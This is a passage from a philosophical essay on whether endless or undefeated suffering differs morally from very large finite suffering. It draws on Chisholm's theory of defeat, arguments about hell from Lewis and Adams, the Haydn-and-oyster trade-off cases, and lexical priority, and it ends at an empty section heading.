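# Endless and undefeated suffering: whether it differs morally from very large finite suffering, and what follows for AI risk

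## What "endless" and "undefeated" mean

Endless suffering has no last moment. Theologians have long argued about it in debates over hell, and writers on artificial intelligence have more recently asked whether machines could undergo or inflict it. The moral question is whether it differs in kind from finite suffering, even a trillion years of it, or only in amount. Endless suffering is often discussed together with *undefeated* suffering, which means, roughly, that nothing ever makes it good. Suffering can be endless or undefeated without being both.

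### Very large, unbounded and infinite amounts

If each year of a torment of constant intensity counts as one unit of suffering, a torment that lasts a trillion years adds up to a trillion units, which is a very large but finite amount. An *s-risk* (short for "suffering risk") is a risk of suffering far greater in amount than all the suffering on Earth so far. That suffering can be finite, because the definition doesn't require it to be endless.

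Now suppose someone rolls a die once a year, and the sufferer goes free on a six. The length of the suffering is unbounded, because for any number of years there is some chance that it lasts longer. But the chance that a six never comes up is zero, and the average term is six years. "Unbounded" here describes the range of possible terms, each of which is finite.

Finally, suppose there is no die and the torment has no last year. After a thousand years the sufferer has gone through a thousand units of suffering, and after a trillion years, a trillion. The total eventually exceeds any given finite number, but it is finite at every moment. Only the suffering over the whole course is infinite. So if two people are in their five-hundredth year, and one will go free after a trillion years while the other never will, they have suffered the same amount so far (leaving aside what each knows and dreads).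 If the second is worse off, the difference lies in what is still to come.

Endless suffering can have a finite total. Suppose the first year contains 1 unit of suffering, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on, halving every year for ever. The running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and after *n* years the total is 2 − (1/2)^(*n*−1), which approaches 2 but never exceeds it. Three years at the starting intensity would contain more suffering than this endless sequence. The total stays finite only if the suffering fades fast enough. If the yearly amounts are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the intensity also falls towards zero, but the total grows without limit.

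All these sums assume that "half as bad" is meaningful. They need a ratio scale, which has a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit, like the scales for mass and length. An ordinal scale only ranks suffering from less bad to worse, without measuring how much worse. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (Zimmerman 2015) uses the simplest ratio-scale theory as an illustration. This theory multiplies duration by intensity, so ten units of time at intensity five make fifty. It is doubtful whether real suffering can be measured this way, and some of the claims below depend on such measurement much more than others.

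### Balancing off and defeat

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1916–1999) drew the distinction behind the word "undefeated" when he asked how the value of a whole depends on the values of its parts. In the easy cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* explains, we give each good part a positive number and each bad part a negative one, and the whole is worth the sum. The good and the bad then balance each other off. If an evening contains an hour of back pain, worth −10, and dinner with old friends, worth +15, the evening is worth +5. The pain is as bad as it would have been without the dinner, and anyone who could remove it and keep the dinner should do so.

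Defeat works differently. A woman believes that she has treated her brother badly, and the thought pains her. The pain is bad, but it is a fitting response to what she thinks she did. On Chisholm's view, the whole state, her being pained at her own wrongdoing, may be less bad than the pain in it, or neutral, or even good, although no pleasure has been added to offset the pain. (She may be wrong about her brother, which is why Chisholm does not count the wrongdoing itself as part of the whole.) Removing the pain would also remove what was valuable, because she would then feel no remorse and would simply not mind having done what she thinks was wrong. A good part can also be defeated. When someone enjoys another person's pain, the pleasure is good, but the whole state is worth less than the pleasure.

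The pain of remorse is therefore not a means to something good. Floyd (2019), in *Organic Unities*, draws on the British philosopher G. E. Moore's point that an end can exist without the means that usually produces it, but a whole cannot exist without its parts. Painful surgery that saves a life is a means to an end. A better anaesthetic would remove the pain and keep the benefit, so the benefit outweighs the pain but does not defeat it.

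Chisholm also gave a formal definition of defeat, which Lemos (1994) sets out in *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*. A whole W defeats some of the badness of B when B is a bad part of W, B is worse than W, and any good part of W that is better than W is also part of B. The last condition excludes mere balancing. In the evening above, the pain (−10) is worse than the evening (+5), but the dinner (+15) is better than the evening and is not part of the pain, so the evening does not defeat the pain. The remorse case has no good part, so it meets the last condition and fits the definition. Lemos considers it a merit that the definition does not use a sum of values.

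Defeat comes in degrees. Zimmerman, writing about the defeat of goodness, distinguishes mitigation (the whole is still good, but less good than the part), nullification (the whole is not good at all) and inversion (the whole is positively bad). The same degrees apply to badness. Chisholm's definition, which refers to "some of the badness", covers a whole that only mitigates some suffering, but such a whole is still bad. Suffering is defeated outright, or made good, only when the whole is no longer bad.

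Undefeated suffering is suffering that is not part of any whole that defeats it. The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams, in *Horrendous Evil and the Goodness of God*, also requires the defeating whole to lie within the sufferer's own life. Suffering that improves the universe at one person's expense therefore still counts as undefeated for that person. Chisholm developed the idea of defeat to show how a good God *could* have permitted evil, but he thought a wise defender of God would admit to not knowing whether the world's actual evils are defeated.

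### Whether such wholes exist

Defeat requires organic unities, Moore's term in *Principia Ethica* (1903) for wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. The least controversial example is a painting, which an ugly patch of colour can make more beautiful. For moral value, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* reports an argument from the British moral philosopher W. D. Ross. In one world a good person is happy and a bad one unhappy, and in another the good person is unhappy and the bad one happy. If virtue and happiness are worth +10 each, and vice and unhappiness −10 each, both worlds sum to zero, yet Ross thought the first plainly better. If he was right, the arrangement of the parts matters as well as their values. Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013) recounts a similar argument about the shape of a life: days that get steadily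 better seem to make a better life than the same days in reverse order. Critics answer that an upward path may merely have good effects, which we mistake for value in the path itself.

A more general way to resist is to look for a part that the tally missed. In Zimmerman's example, a case of malicious pleasure is worth −10 overall and the bare pleasure in it is worth +5. Moore would assign the missing −15 to the whole "as a whole". A critic will suspect that it belongs to an overlooked part, such as the person's having an inappropriate emotion, in which case plain addition works. In the case of remorse, the overlooked part would be a good one, the fittingness of the response, which balances off the pain. Another general way to resist, which Heathwood traces to Kant, is to say that the value of a part depends on its surroundings. Kant held that happiness is good only in a person of good will,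 and one might likewise hold that the pain of remorse was never bad in the first place.

Zimmerman proposes that the bare state "John is pleased" includes too little to have any value, whether good, bad or neutral. Only fuller states have value, such as John's being pleased at Mary's pain, so there is no goodness for the malice to defeat. Lemos objects that "Jane is in pain" would then lack value too, yet surely anyone would prefer John's being pleased to Jane's being in pain. Zimmerman replies that we prefer it because of the fuller states behind each description.

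That reply has some force for pleasure but less for suffering, which is the case that matters here. Zimmerman considers compassion, the pain one person feels at another's pain, and grants for the sake of argument that pain of a definite length and intensity is bad even there. He then suggests that compassion has a hidden good part, the appropriateness of the feeling, though he says he has no argument for this and knows of no good reason against it. He leaves open whether organic unities exist. *Organic Unities and the Problem of Evil* (2019) continues the dispute with Lemos, arguing that his answer to the thinness proposal may fail and that, if it does, the problem of evil may be harder than some defenders of God suppose.

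If the critics are right, nothing ever defeats any suffering, so "undefeated" would apply to a stubbed toe as much as to torture and wouldn't distinguish between them. I think this problem is smaller than it sounds.

A critic who explains remorse by a hidden good part must still grant that this good comes only with the pain, whereas the dinner could have come without the backache. One can therefore redraw the distinction as one between goods inherent in some suffering and goods that merely accompany it. Zimmerman himself observes that the two camps usually agree about which wholes are good and which are bad.

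### Four combinations

Endlessness concerns when suffering stops, and defeat concerns what it belongs to. Each of the four pairings has a possible case:

| | Defeated | Undefeated |
|---|---|---|
| **Finite** | A week of fitting remorse | Slow death by starvation that serves nothing |
| **Endless** | Remorse that never stops and never ceases to be fitting | Eternal torment that serves nothing |

Endless remorse is the entry that looks odd. If remorse over a finite wrong stayed fitting for ever, the suffering would have no last moment and would still belong to a whole that makes it good. Someone may doubt that remorse could stay fitting for ever, but that doubt is about the case rather than the concepts.

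Endless deserved punishment is the more familiar candidate, but it fits less neatly. According to Heathwood, Moore held that an evildoer's suffering under punishment can combine with his past wickedness to make a whole less bad than the wickedness alone. If the wickedness has a value of −20, the suffering −10 and the whole −15, adding the suffering improves matters by 5. But the suffering is not worse than the whole, so on Chisholm's definition the whole defeats some of the wickedness's badness and none of the suffering's. The whole would have to be better than −10 to defeat the suffering as well. Adams's stricter sense also requires the defeating whole to be contained in the punished person's own life.

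The two properties might still be connected in fact. Early misery can be redeemed if the life later gets better, but torment that fills the whole future leaves no time for that. The pain of remorse, however, can be redeemed without any later improvement.

### Four claims

People who say that endless suffering is special may mean any of four things, here in order of strength:

1. The *same-intensity claim*: endless suffering is worse than any finite stretch of suffering of the same intensity.
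2. The *any-intensity claim*: endless suffering of a given intensity is worse than any finite stretch, however intense.
3. The *any-probability claim*: any chance of endless suffering, however small, outweighs any finite harm.
4. The *difference-in-kind claim*: endless, undefeated suffering is bad in a way that no measure of amount captures.

The any-probability claim implies the any-intensity claim, since certainty is the highest probability, and the any-intensity claim implies the same-intensity claim. The difference-in-kind claim comes last because it is not about amounts. It does not imply the others, since something can be bad in its own way without outranking everything else.

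The same-intensity claim needs only the premise that more of the same suffering is worse. Endless suffering at a given intensity includes a million years at that intensity and then continues, so it is worse than the million years alone. The same holds for any other finite duration. The argument requires only an ordinal scale, with no addition or infinite quantities. The premise seems hard to reject, so the dispute is over the other three claims.

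Moving from the same-intensity claim to the any-intensity claim requires a view about *aggregation*, which is how the values of separate moments or people combine into one overall value. Suppose each further year of a constant pain adds half as much badness as the year before. A longer pain is then always worse, so the same-intensity claim holds. But an eternity of the pain is only twice as bad as its first year, so a single year of something ten times as bad as that first year would be worse. *Pure time discounting*, which gives a harm less weight only because it comes later, can produce this pattern. Adding the years without discounting gives an infinite total, and the any-intensity claim follows. It also follows if endlessness has *lexical priority*, meaning that it outranks another consideration whatever the amount of the second. Ross, for example, thought that any amount of virtue is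 better than any amount of pleasure.

An endless mild pain and an endless agony both add up to an infinite total, so we can't tell from the totals that the agony is worse. The *hyperreal numbers*, which extend the real numbers to include many different infinite and infinitely small values, offer one way to rank them.

The any-probability claim adds a view about risk. If one multiplies the badness of an outcome by its chance, a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite harm is still infinitely bad, and therefore worse than any certain finite harm. *Fanaticism* is the general view that a tiny chance of a large enough outcome can outweigh any certain ordinary outcome. One can accept the any-intensity claim and reject the any-probability claim.

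Only the difference-in-kind claim mentions defeat, which gives it some support. A measure of amount can capture how long and how intense suffering is, but not whether it belongs to a whole that makes it good. But finite suffering can also be undefeated, as when a person starves to death in a month for nothing. A defender of the claim must therefore show what endlessness adds to undefeated suffering, other than more of it.

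## Hell as a test case

The oldest developed arguments about endless suffering concern hell. *Hell and the God of Justice* (Adams, 1975) describes the conception that has predominated for much of the history of the Christian church, in which God punishes disobedience with everlasting torment and total unhappiness, with no hope of escape. Augustine (354–430), whose theology shaped the Western version, took the lake of fire literally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought*, he held that a miracle lets the damned burn without being consumed. He justified their torment only as deserved, and did not think its main purpose was to correct them, deter others or protect the innocent.

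Buckareff and Plug (2013), in *Hell and the Problem of Evil*, describe the residents of the traditional hell as having negative well-being both at every moment and in total. These are separate conditions, because endless suffering doesn't guarantee a negative total. Suppose someone's earthly life was worth +800 and they then suffer 10 units a year in hell. After eighty years the suffering has cancelled the earlier good, and from then on the deficit grows without limit. But if the suffering starts at 10 units in the first year and halves every year after that, it never adds up to more than 20 units. The person still suffers at every moment forever, but their total well-being never falls below +780. The arguments about hell assume that the torment does not fade.

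### Lewis on how bad hell is

David Lewis (1941–2001), an American philosopher best known for his work on possible worlds, left an outline on hell when he died. The philosopher Philip Kitcher turned it into the essay *Divine evil* (2007). Loewer and Schaffer (2015), in *A Companion to David Lewis*, print a letter of July 2000 that contains the substance of the outline. In the letter Lewis calls the usual problem of evil, which concerns the evils that God fails to prevent, something of a sideshow. The real trouble, he thinks, is the evil that Christians attribute to God himself. Together the letter and the essay give an argument in six steps:

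1. God punishes insubordination with torment that never ends and that is unimaginably more intense than earthly suffering.
2. In both time and intensity, this torment is infinitely worse than all the suffering and sin in the history of life.
3. So God does something infinitely worse than the worst tyrants did.
4. No insubordination deserves such a punishment, so the punishment is monstrously unjust.
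5. Anyone who inflicts it, or is even disposed to inflict it, is horrendously evil.
6. People who knowingly worship such a God endorse the evil.

Lewis mentions the disposition because of universalists, Christians who believe that nobody will be damned in the end. He argues that if nobody is damned only because everyone eventually gives in, God still has the evil disposition but never has occasion to act on it.

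Only step 2 is about how bad endless suffering is. The rest concerns what people deserve and who is to blame.

The part of step 2 about time is easy to reconstruct. Suppose all the suffering and sin in history comes to a hundred billion billion units. One damned person who suffers a single unit a year will pass that total after a hundred billion billion years, and will then have just as much torment ahead as on the first day. This applies the any-intensity claim to a comparison between one person and every creature that ever lived. The argument assumes that history contains a finite amount of evil and that later years of torment count as much as earlier ones. A critic who refuses to add up the pains of different creatures can still compare the torment with the worst single life in history, and the torment is worse.

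Lewis's claim about intensity is harder to interpret, because a pain can be unimaginably intense and still finite. If the intensity of hell were infinite, a single hour there would be infinitely bad, and it would hardly matter that the torment never ends. If the intensity is finite, hell is infinitely bad only because it never ends, and an endless toothache would also be infinitely worse than all the evil in history. His wording doesn't separate intensity from duration, and readers who agree with him may be responding to either.

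His accusation doesn't depend on the premise. In the letter he says only that the punishment is entirely disproportionate to the crime, which would also be true of a trillion-year sentence.

Two replies to Lewis do not dispute step 2. In *The Justice and Goodness of Hell* (2011), Lamont draws on the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas to answer both the charge that hell is unjust and the charge that God is a monster for allowing something so dreadful, even if it is just. He argues that endless punishment is just because the damned freely choose evil forever, and that punishing people who do not repent is bad for them but good "absolutely speaking". He therefore accepts that the suffering is endless and bad for the sufferer. Matching endless punishment to endless wrongdoing would also be pointless if a punishment's length did not affect its severity.

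Rooney (2024), in *'Hell? Yes!'*, discusses the philosopher Laura Ekstrom's version of Lewis's argument, which says that it cannot be a person's own fault that they end up in hell, so it would have to be God's. Rooney defends the older Christian view that anyone who commits a serious sin has preferred something incompatible with God, even if they weren't thinking about God. Similarly, someone who decides to drink water has chosen not to drink milk, even if they never thought about milk. If Rooney is right, the sinner is at fault rather than God, but the sinner's suffering is just as great.

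Believers can also use the premise that endless torment eventually exceeds all the evil in history. If it does, then so does endless bliss, and the happiness of one saved person would outweigh every earthly horror. If one person is saved and another is damned, both totals are infinite, so ordinary subtraction gives no answer. Adams thinks such sums miss the point because they set one person's suffering against another person's good.

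### Adams on horrors and the sufferer's own life

Adams calls an evil *horrendous* if it gives everyone a prima facie reason to doubt that the life of a person who does or suffers it could be a great good to that person on the whole. (A prima facie reason is one that further facts may overcome.) Her examples, none of which is endless, include torture that aims to break up the victim's personality and having to choose which of one's children terrorists will execute.

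For Adams, facts about the rest of the universe don't overcome the doubt, because the doubt is about whether this life is good for the person living it. Adams therefore looks for the answer inside that life. One example is a victim who broke down under torture and turned traitor. Learning that someone is now torturing the torturer, in perfect retributive balance, would give the victim no further reason to think life worthwhile, and it would give the torturer a reason to doubt that his own life is. Similarly, a truck driver who has accidentally run over his beloved child would not be consoled to hear that the accident was a side effect of the best world God could make.

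Adams is more hesitant about why balancing off is not enough. In 1989 she was still inclined to think that face-to-face intimacy with God, a good beyond comparison with any earthly good or evil, would make any life a great good on the whole just by outweighing its horrors. She wanted defeat as well because people look for meaning in what happens to them, and a God who respected that would give them some. *Disability and the Theodicy of Defeat* (Timpe and Cobb 2017) illustrates the difference with an example from her later work. Ralph and Sam are soldiers who became friends in the trenches. They would not have enlisted if they had known how bad it would be, and they would never go through it again. But they don't wish the war away, because it has become part of one of the most valuable friendships of their lives. If they had only had a long and pleasant retirement, they might have called their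 lives good on balance and still wished that the war had never happened. Adams adds that sufferers must recognise at least some of this meaning for themselves.

Adams's argument against an eternal hell, which Buckareff and Plug take from a 1993 paper, has three premises: an omnipotent God could avoid consigning anyone to hell for ever, an omniscient God would know how to avoid it, and a perfectly good God would want to. So if God has all three attributes, nobody is in hell for ever. The premise about goodness is the contested one. Adams supports it by arguing that evil engulfs or defeats whatever was good in the life of anyone who suffers eternal punishment.

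*Eternal Hell and Impaired Agency* (Hadsell, 2020) quotes her remark that earthly horrors give a prima facie reason to doubt that a person's life can be a great good to them, while eternal hell gives a *conclusive* one.

Adams concludes that God eventually saves everyone, if necessary by overriding their choices. She thinks human agency is so damaged, and so small beside God's, that overriding it is like a mother changing her baby's nappy without its consent. Hadsell accepts her account of horrendous evils and her demand that God defeat them, but rejects this conclusion. He borrows the philosopher Jerry Walls's idea that God gives each person the greatest influence towards good that leaves their freedom intact. Someone whose violent father has left her with an image of a hateful God would first have time to recover, as in long and ideal therapy. She would then decide for herself, and might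 still refuse.

Adams had already objected that repairs on this scale would themselves interfere with a person's freedom, and that a fresh start does not defeat the earlier horrors. Hadsell's comparison with therapy is a fair answer to the first objection, since gradual recovery doesn't seem to violate anyone's will. It is a weaker answer to the second. Adams requires God to *guarantee* that the horrors in a person's life are defeated, while Hadsell offers a good opportunity for it. For the woman who recovers and still refuses God, both the abuse and the hell that follows stay undefeated. Hadsell may be right that a good God owes people no more than the opportunity, but that would not refute Adams's judgment of what an eternity in hell does to a life.

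### From endless to undefeated

If endless suffering differs in kind from very large finite suffering, endlessness must add something besides more suffering. Adams's move from a prima facie to a conclusive reason suggests that endlessness may rule out defeat. In her stricter sense, suffering is defeated only if the sufferers find meaning in what they went through. Ralph and Sam find it by looking back after the war, and she expects the saved to find it by looking back from heaven. If endless torment fills every later moment, it leaves no time from which to look back and so can never be defeated.

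However, people can sometimes find meaning while they are still suffering. Adams describes a two-year-old heart patient who cannot understand why it needs the operation but is convinced of its mother's love by her care and presence while it hurts. To exclude cases like this, the torment must be so overwhelming that the sufferer cannot make sense of anything while it lasts. It must also be unbroken, because someone who suffers for ever but has one clear week in every century has endless opportunities to reflect on the suffering. Endlessness alone, then, does not keep suffering undefeated. The torment must be overwhelming and continuous for the rest of the person's existence.

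Undefeated suffering can be finite. If death is the end, a person who dies under torture has no later time at which to find meaning in it, so even brief agony that lasts until death rules out redemption as firmly as endless agony does. Adams avoids this conclusion because she believes in a life after death, in which God can still help the victim. Timpe and Cobb rely on the same belief when they suggest that God may heal people with severe cognitive disabilities after death, so that they too can find meaning in their lives.

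The two victims still differ, because only one has stopped suffering. This difference makes the endless case worse, but the same-intensity claim already accounts for it.

The argument also depends on the requirement that sufferers recognise the meaning of their suffering. Chisholm's definition of defeat has no such requirement, so on his account an endless pain could be part of a whole that defeats it even if the sufferer never notices. The usual candidate for such a whole is retribution, as in Moore's view of punishment. But if a wrong deserves a thousand years of pain, the pain of year 1,001 is undeserved and no retributive whole includes it, so retribution could defeat endless pain only if the sufferer deserved endless pain.

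On the account that Lamont takes from Aquinas, people who go on choosing evil for ever can deserve each new year of pain for that year's choices. For this to defeat the pain in Chisholm's sense, the pain together with its being deserved would have to be less bad than the pain alone. Few people without a prior commitment to retribution will find that plausible, but it is coherent, so pain could in principle be both endless and defeated.

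In Adams's sense, by contrast, retributive punishment does not defeat the sinner's suffering, because the sufferer's life must be a great good *to the person who lives it*. The sin and the punishment are both parts of the sinner's life, but Lamont concedes that the punishment is bad for the sinner. Adams denies that such a reversal is defeat. In a passage that Hadsell quotes, she writes that when God sends the righteous to bliss and the wicked to torture, the two groups swap positions and evil is only balanced off.

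A further problem for the retributive defence is whether justice really needs the pain. Harris (2025), in *The Problem of Hell, Efficacious Grace, and Skeptical Infernalism*, sets two conditions for a good that could explain why God permits some suffering. It must be at least as good as the suffering is bad, and God must be unable to prevent the suffering without losing the good or allowing something as bad or worse. If endless torment is infinitely bad, the justice of it would have to be infinitely good. Harris presses the other condition. Christians believe that God forgives people who have done nothing to earn it and remains perfectly just. God could then have forgiven the damned as well, at no cost to justice. (Harris still defends belief in hell, by appeal to reasons of God's that human beings do not know.)

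### Whether existence in hell could be worth having

Buckareff and Plug replied to Lewis in a later chapter, where they give up the idea that hell is a torment. They suggest that God provides hell out of love for people who want to live apart from him, and that the residents can always accept his grace. A resident's well-being may then be positive, and even infinite if the person stays forever, though the quality of life is far below that of heaven. Lewis unintentionally gave this view some support in his letter. He replied to Christians who describe hell as alienation from God that he was a contented atheist and could testify that the condition is nothing like torment.

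If they are right about such a hell, endlessness is not bad in itself. If wellbeing stays at a constant level, endlessness makes a bad existence infinitely bad and a mildly good one infinitely good.

Mixed cases are more awkward for the difference-in-kind claim. A resident might have 10 units of suffering and 11 of enjoyment every year, forever. The total suffering grows without limit, and nothing defeats it, because the enjoyment is merely added to it. But the resident gains one unit a year, so on an ordinary reckoning this life is good on the whole, even though its suffering is endless and undefeated. Defenders of the claim could reply that no amount of enjoyment makes up for suffering of this kind, but that reply relies on lexical priority, which needs its own argument. Or they could restrict the claim to torment that leaves room for nothing else, as in the traditional hell.

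Even unmixed suffering might be worth enduring if being alive were good in itself. Some philosophers hold that life would still have positive value if we set aside everything that makes it better or worse. If bare existence were worth 3 units a year, a person with 2 units of suffering a year and no enjoyment would still have a life worth living. *The Neutrality of Life* argues instead that life itself is neutral and that a life is worth living only because of the goods it contains. A person in unbroken torment would then have nothing to compensate for the suffering. The dispute matters only for mild hells, since severe torment would outweigh any modest value of bare existence.

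### Judgments about hell without the theology

If we set aside God, sin and worship, hell is a person in torment that never stops. Lewis thinks this is infinitely bad, and Lamont, on the other side, accepts that it is dreadful for the person. Their agreement is weak evidence that endlessness itself matters morally, because Lewis's argument would lose only the word "infinitely" if the torment lasted a trillion years instead. The punishment would still be grossly disproportionate, the punisher would still be worse than any tyrant, and the worshippers would still be endorsing it.

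Other objections to hell also apply if the torment is very long rather than endless. The philosopher Ted Sider points out that any standard for admission to heaven will admit one person and exclude another who is almost exactly like them. It would be unjust to give the first bliss and the second eternal torment, and about as unjust if the torment lasted a trillion years. Horror at hell is therefore very weak evidence on whether endless suffering differs in kind from very long suffering.

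The traditional hell also combines endlessness with extreme pain, captivity and despair, any of which would be horrifying alone. Despair depends on what the sufferer believes, so a prisoner who wrongly believes the torment will never end may despair as deeply in the first year as one whose torment really is endless.

Adams's argument about the responsibility of sinners also gives a more general reason for caution. She argues that people cannot adequately conceive of suffering that they cannot experience, and that damnation is beyond our powers of conception. She concludes that sinners cannot fully understand what they are risking, so it would be unjust to hold them fully responsible. But if nobody can adequately conceive of endless torment, philosophers can't either, and they cannot rely on a clear grasp of it to judge whether it is infinitely worse than a trillion years of torment or merely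 longer. Either judgment needs support from principles that we can test on smaller cases.

One of Adams's tests begins with finite horrors. She asks whether a reasonable person would enter a world as a human being without knowing which human being they would be. She thinks the answer is no if the world's all-powerful ruler leaves earthly horrors undefeated, and all the more so if some or most people suffer eternal torment. The test gives some support to her view that undefeated horrors within a single life matter whatever happens elsewhere. It doesn't show that endless horrors have a special moral status, because she treats eternal torment as a stronger instance of the same thing.

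Her test also mixes the badness of an outcome with its probability, as Pascal's wager does. "Some" people might be half of humanity or one person in a trillion, and someone could refuse to enter the first world but accept the second. The philosopher Kenneth Himma's argument about parenthood, which Buckareff and Plug report, has the same problem. He argues that even a believer who is sure of her own salvation should not have children, because she cannot ensure that they will escape hell. A parent might accept this argument if one child in ten were damned and reject it if one in a trillion were, while thinking hell equally bad in both cases.

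## Endless mild pain against finite agony

Trade-off cases separate endlessness from extreme pain, which the traditional hell combines, by making the endless suffering mild and the finite suffering extreme.

Suppose one person spends a million years in agony, at 1,000 units of suffering a year. The total is a billion units. Another person has a slight itch, at 0.001 units a year, that never stops. After a trillion years the itch also adds up to a billion units, and from then on its total is larger. If we simply add up the suffering, the endless itch is worse. The any-intensity claim has the same implication, which many people find impossible to believe.

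An itch lasting two trillion years is finite, yet it adds up to twice as much suffering as this agony. An endless itch exceeds every finite agony, however long and intense. But people who reject the verdict about the endless itch will usually reject it about the two-trillion-year itch too, because they object to trading intensity for duration, which has little to do with infinity.

### Oysters, Haydn and the Drab Eternity

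Most published cases that compare a long, mild experience with a shorter, more intense one are about pleasure. The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a human life with an "oyster-like" one, which has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. As Kraut (2017) explains in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, McTaggart imagined the human having a million years of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure, and still held that a long enough oyster life would be better, and that an even longer one would be a million times better.

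Roger Crisp posed the comparison as a choice in a 1997 book on John Stuart Mill, in a passage that BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces. An angel offers a soul waiting to be born the life of either the composer Joseph Haydn or an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, enjoy success and die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul chooses Haydn, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. The course text *Theories of Well-being* reports that many people would still choose the human life, while some accept that the oyster's would be preferable if it were long enough. *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a blog post that quotes Crisp's passage, favors the oyster's life.

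In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (2004) imagines choosing between another hundred years of extremely high quality, the Century of Ecstasy, and an endless life that is always barely worth living, the Drab Eternity. Nothing in the Drab Eternity is bad, but its only good things are muzak and potatoes. Parfit would prefer the Century of Ecstasy. He says each day of the Drab Eternity would have some value for him, but no amount of that value could be as good for him as the century.

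Kraut also rejects McTaggart's conclusion, and he describes four ways to resist it:

- An oyster has no idea of itself as lasting through time, so its pleasures never add up to more than the present one.
- The pleasures add up for a while, but then reach a limit, after which further pleasure is no longer good for the oyster.
- Each further pleasure adds something, but less and less, so the total approaches a limit that it never passes.
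- Human goods belong to a higher order, so enough of them is better than any amount of the oyster's pleasure.

He prefers the last of these and compares it to marking essays, where a student who writes many C papers is still worse than one who writes a few A papers. But we judge students by the quality of their work rather than its amount, and McTaggart disputes that we should judge lives the same way. Kraut also says that the judgment needs no explanation, because our experience of both kinds of good makes it self-evident. We know from experience what a mild pleasure is like, but nobody has experienced one that lasted thousands of years.

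### Turning the cases round

To test the any-intensity claim, we need to reverse Parfit's choice and compare a century of agony with an endless itch. Anyone who prefers the Century of Ecstasy to the Drab Eternity has some reason to think the century of agony is worse than the itch. But the two comparisons differ in several ways.

Parfit and Kraut both appeal to the variety of what is best in life, such as art, love and understanding. Agony has no such variety and seems to lie on the same scale as an itch, only much further along. Parfit saw a similar difficulty for goods. Cardinal Newman could hold that the smallest sin is worse than any amount of pain, because sin and pain are quite different things. But music shades gradually from Mozart through Haydn down to muzak, and Parfit admits that his view sometimes seems crazy to him. Pains of different intensity seem even more alike than Mozart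 and muzak.

On the other hand, agony destroys abilities that an itch does not, such as the ability to think, care for other people and carry out plans. Knutsson (2016), in an introduction to the philosophical literature on such rankings, reports that Dale Dorsey explains them partly by the importance of projects in a person's life. On this kind of explanation, agony differs from itching in more than intensity.

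Readers may imagine the oyster or the muzak listener growing bored, which makes the long life less attractive. If they also imagine the itch growing monotonous, the endless option again seems worse, but this time that makes the any-intensity claim more plausible. A real itch that lasted for decades would ruin a person's sleep and temper, and would soon do far more than 0.001 units of harm a year. The test works only if the itch and all its effects stay trivial every day.

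Kraut's point about the oyster's sense of time is also much less convincing for suffering. If it held for suffering, a year of agony would be no worse than an hour for an animal that lives in the moment. But the same-intensity claim rests on the premise that more of the same suffering is worse.

### Ranking agony above any amount of itching

One way to avoid the conclusion of the itch calculation is to give extreme suffering lexical priority over mild suffering. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish two strengths of this priority in *Value Superiority* (2015), and Knutsson restates them for bad things. Agony is *strongly* superior to itching in badness if any amount of agony, even a second, is worse than any amount of itching. It is *weakly* superior if some amount of agony, perhaps a thousand years, is worse than any amount of itching.

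Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider only wholes with finitely many parts, so "any amount" here means any finite amount. A thousand years of agony may be worse than every finite itch, but by the same-intensity claim, an endless itch is too. It does not follow that either is worse than the other. To reject the any-intensity claim, one must make the separate judgment that the agony is worse than the *endless* itch. Most people who judge the agony worse than every finite itch will probably also make this judgment.

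Lexical priority is compatible with adding up suffering. In Knutsson's illustration, each situation gets two numbers, the first for the graver kind of suffering and the second for the milder. The situation (−2, −4) is worse than (−1, −5) because we compare the graver kind first and use the milder kind only to break a tie. Adding each kind separately gives a total of (−3, −9). An itch's first number is always zero, however long it lasts, so it is never worse than agony.

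Views differ on where to draw the line between the two kinds. Knutsson reports that Justin Klocksiem draws it low, between mere discomfort, such as a mosquito bite, and genuine pain, such as a skinned knee. Pain from a skinned knee would then, if it lasted long enough, be worse than any amount of itching. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* describes a much higher line, at suffering so intense that the sufferer cannot consent to it. On that view, a single instance of such unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of mild, bearable suffering.

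A line at either place refutes only part of the any-intensity claim. Suppose suffering becomes unbearable at 90 units a year, and compare endless suffering at 91 with a million years at 1,000. Both are unbearable, so the line does not help us rank them, and the endless suffering is worse if we add up the years. The restricted claim that endless unbearable suffering is worse than any finite suffering is much easier to believe than the verdict about the itch, and it still covers the torments that people actually fear.

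Strong superiority is hard to accept because it implies that we should spare one person a second of agony even if everyone else must then have a headache for life. Weak superiority is easier to accept because it treats agony as worse than any amount of milder pain only if the agony lasts long enough.

Some writers accept a weaker form of priority. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* describes a view on which the most extreme suffering is so bad that no physically realisable amount of suffering below some threshold could be worse. If a day of agony were 10^100 times as bad as a day of itching, suffering would still add up in the ordinary way, but nobody would ever have to choose the agony over the itching. This holds only if endless itches cannot happen, because an endless itch would eventually last more than 10^100 days.

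In an online discussion titled *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture*, a critic of simple addition compares suffering to temperature, arguing that a trillion raindrops at 20°C never add up to the temperature of a plasma bolt at 10,000°C. Temperatures don't add up, but the heat in the raindrops does, and enough raindrops contain more heat than the bolt. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether the badness of suffering adds up like heat or, like temperature, does not.

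Opponents of lexical priority also doubt our judgments about vast quantities. Nobody can picture a trillion years, so the itch may strike us as trivial only because we picture a few weeks of it. Knutsson lists Alastair Norcross, John Broome and Alex Voorhoeve among the philosophers who distrust such judgments. Vinding (2022) replies in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* that we may also neglect intensity. People who have never been tortured may underestimate agony as badly as they underestimate a trillion years. If we make both errors, they bias the comparison in opposite directions, and we don't know which is larger.

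### The small-steps argument

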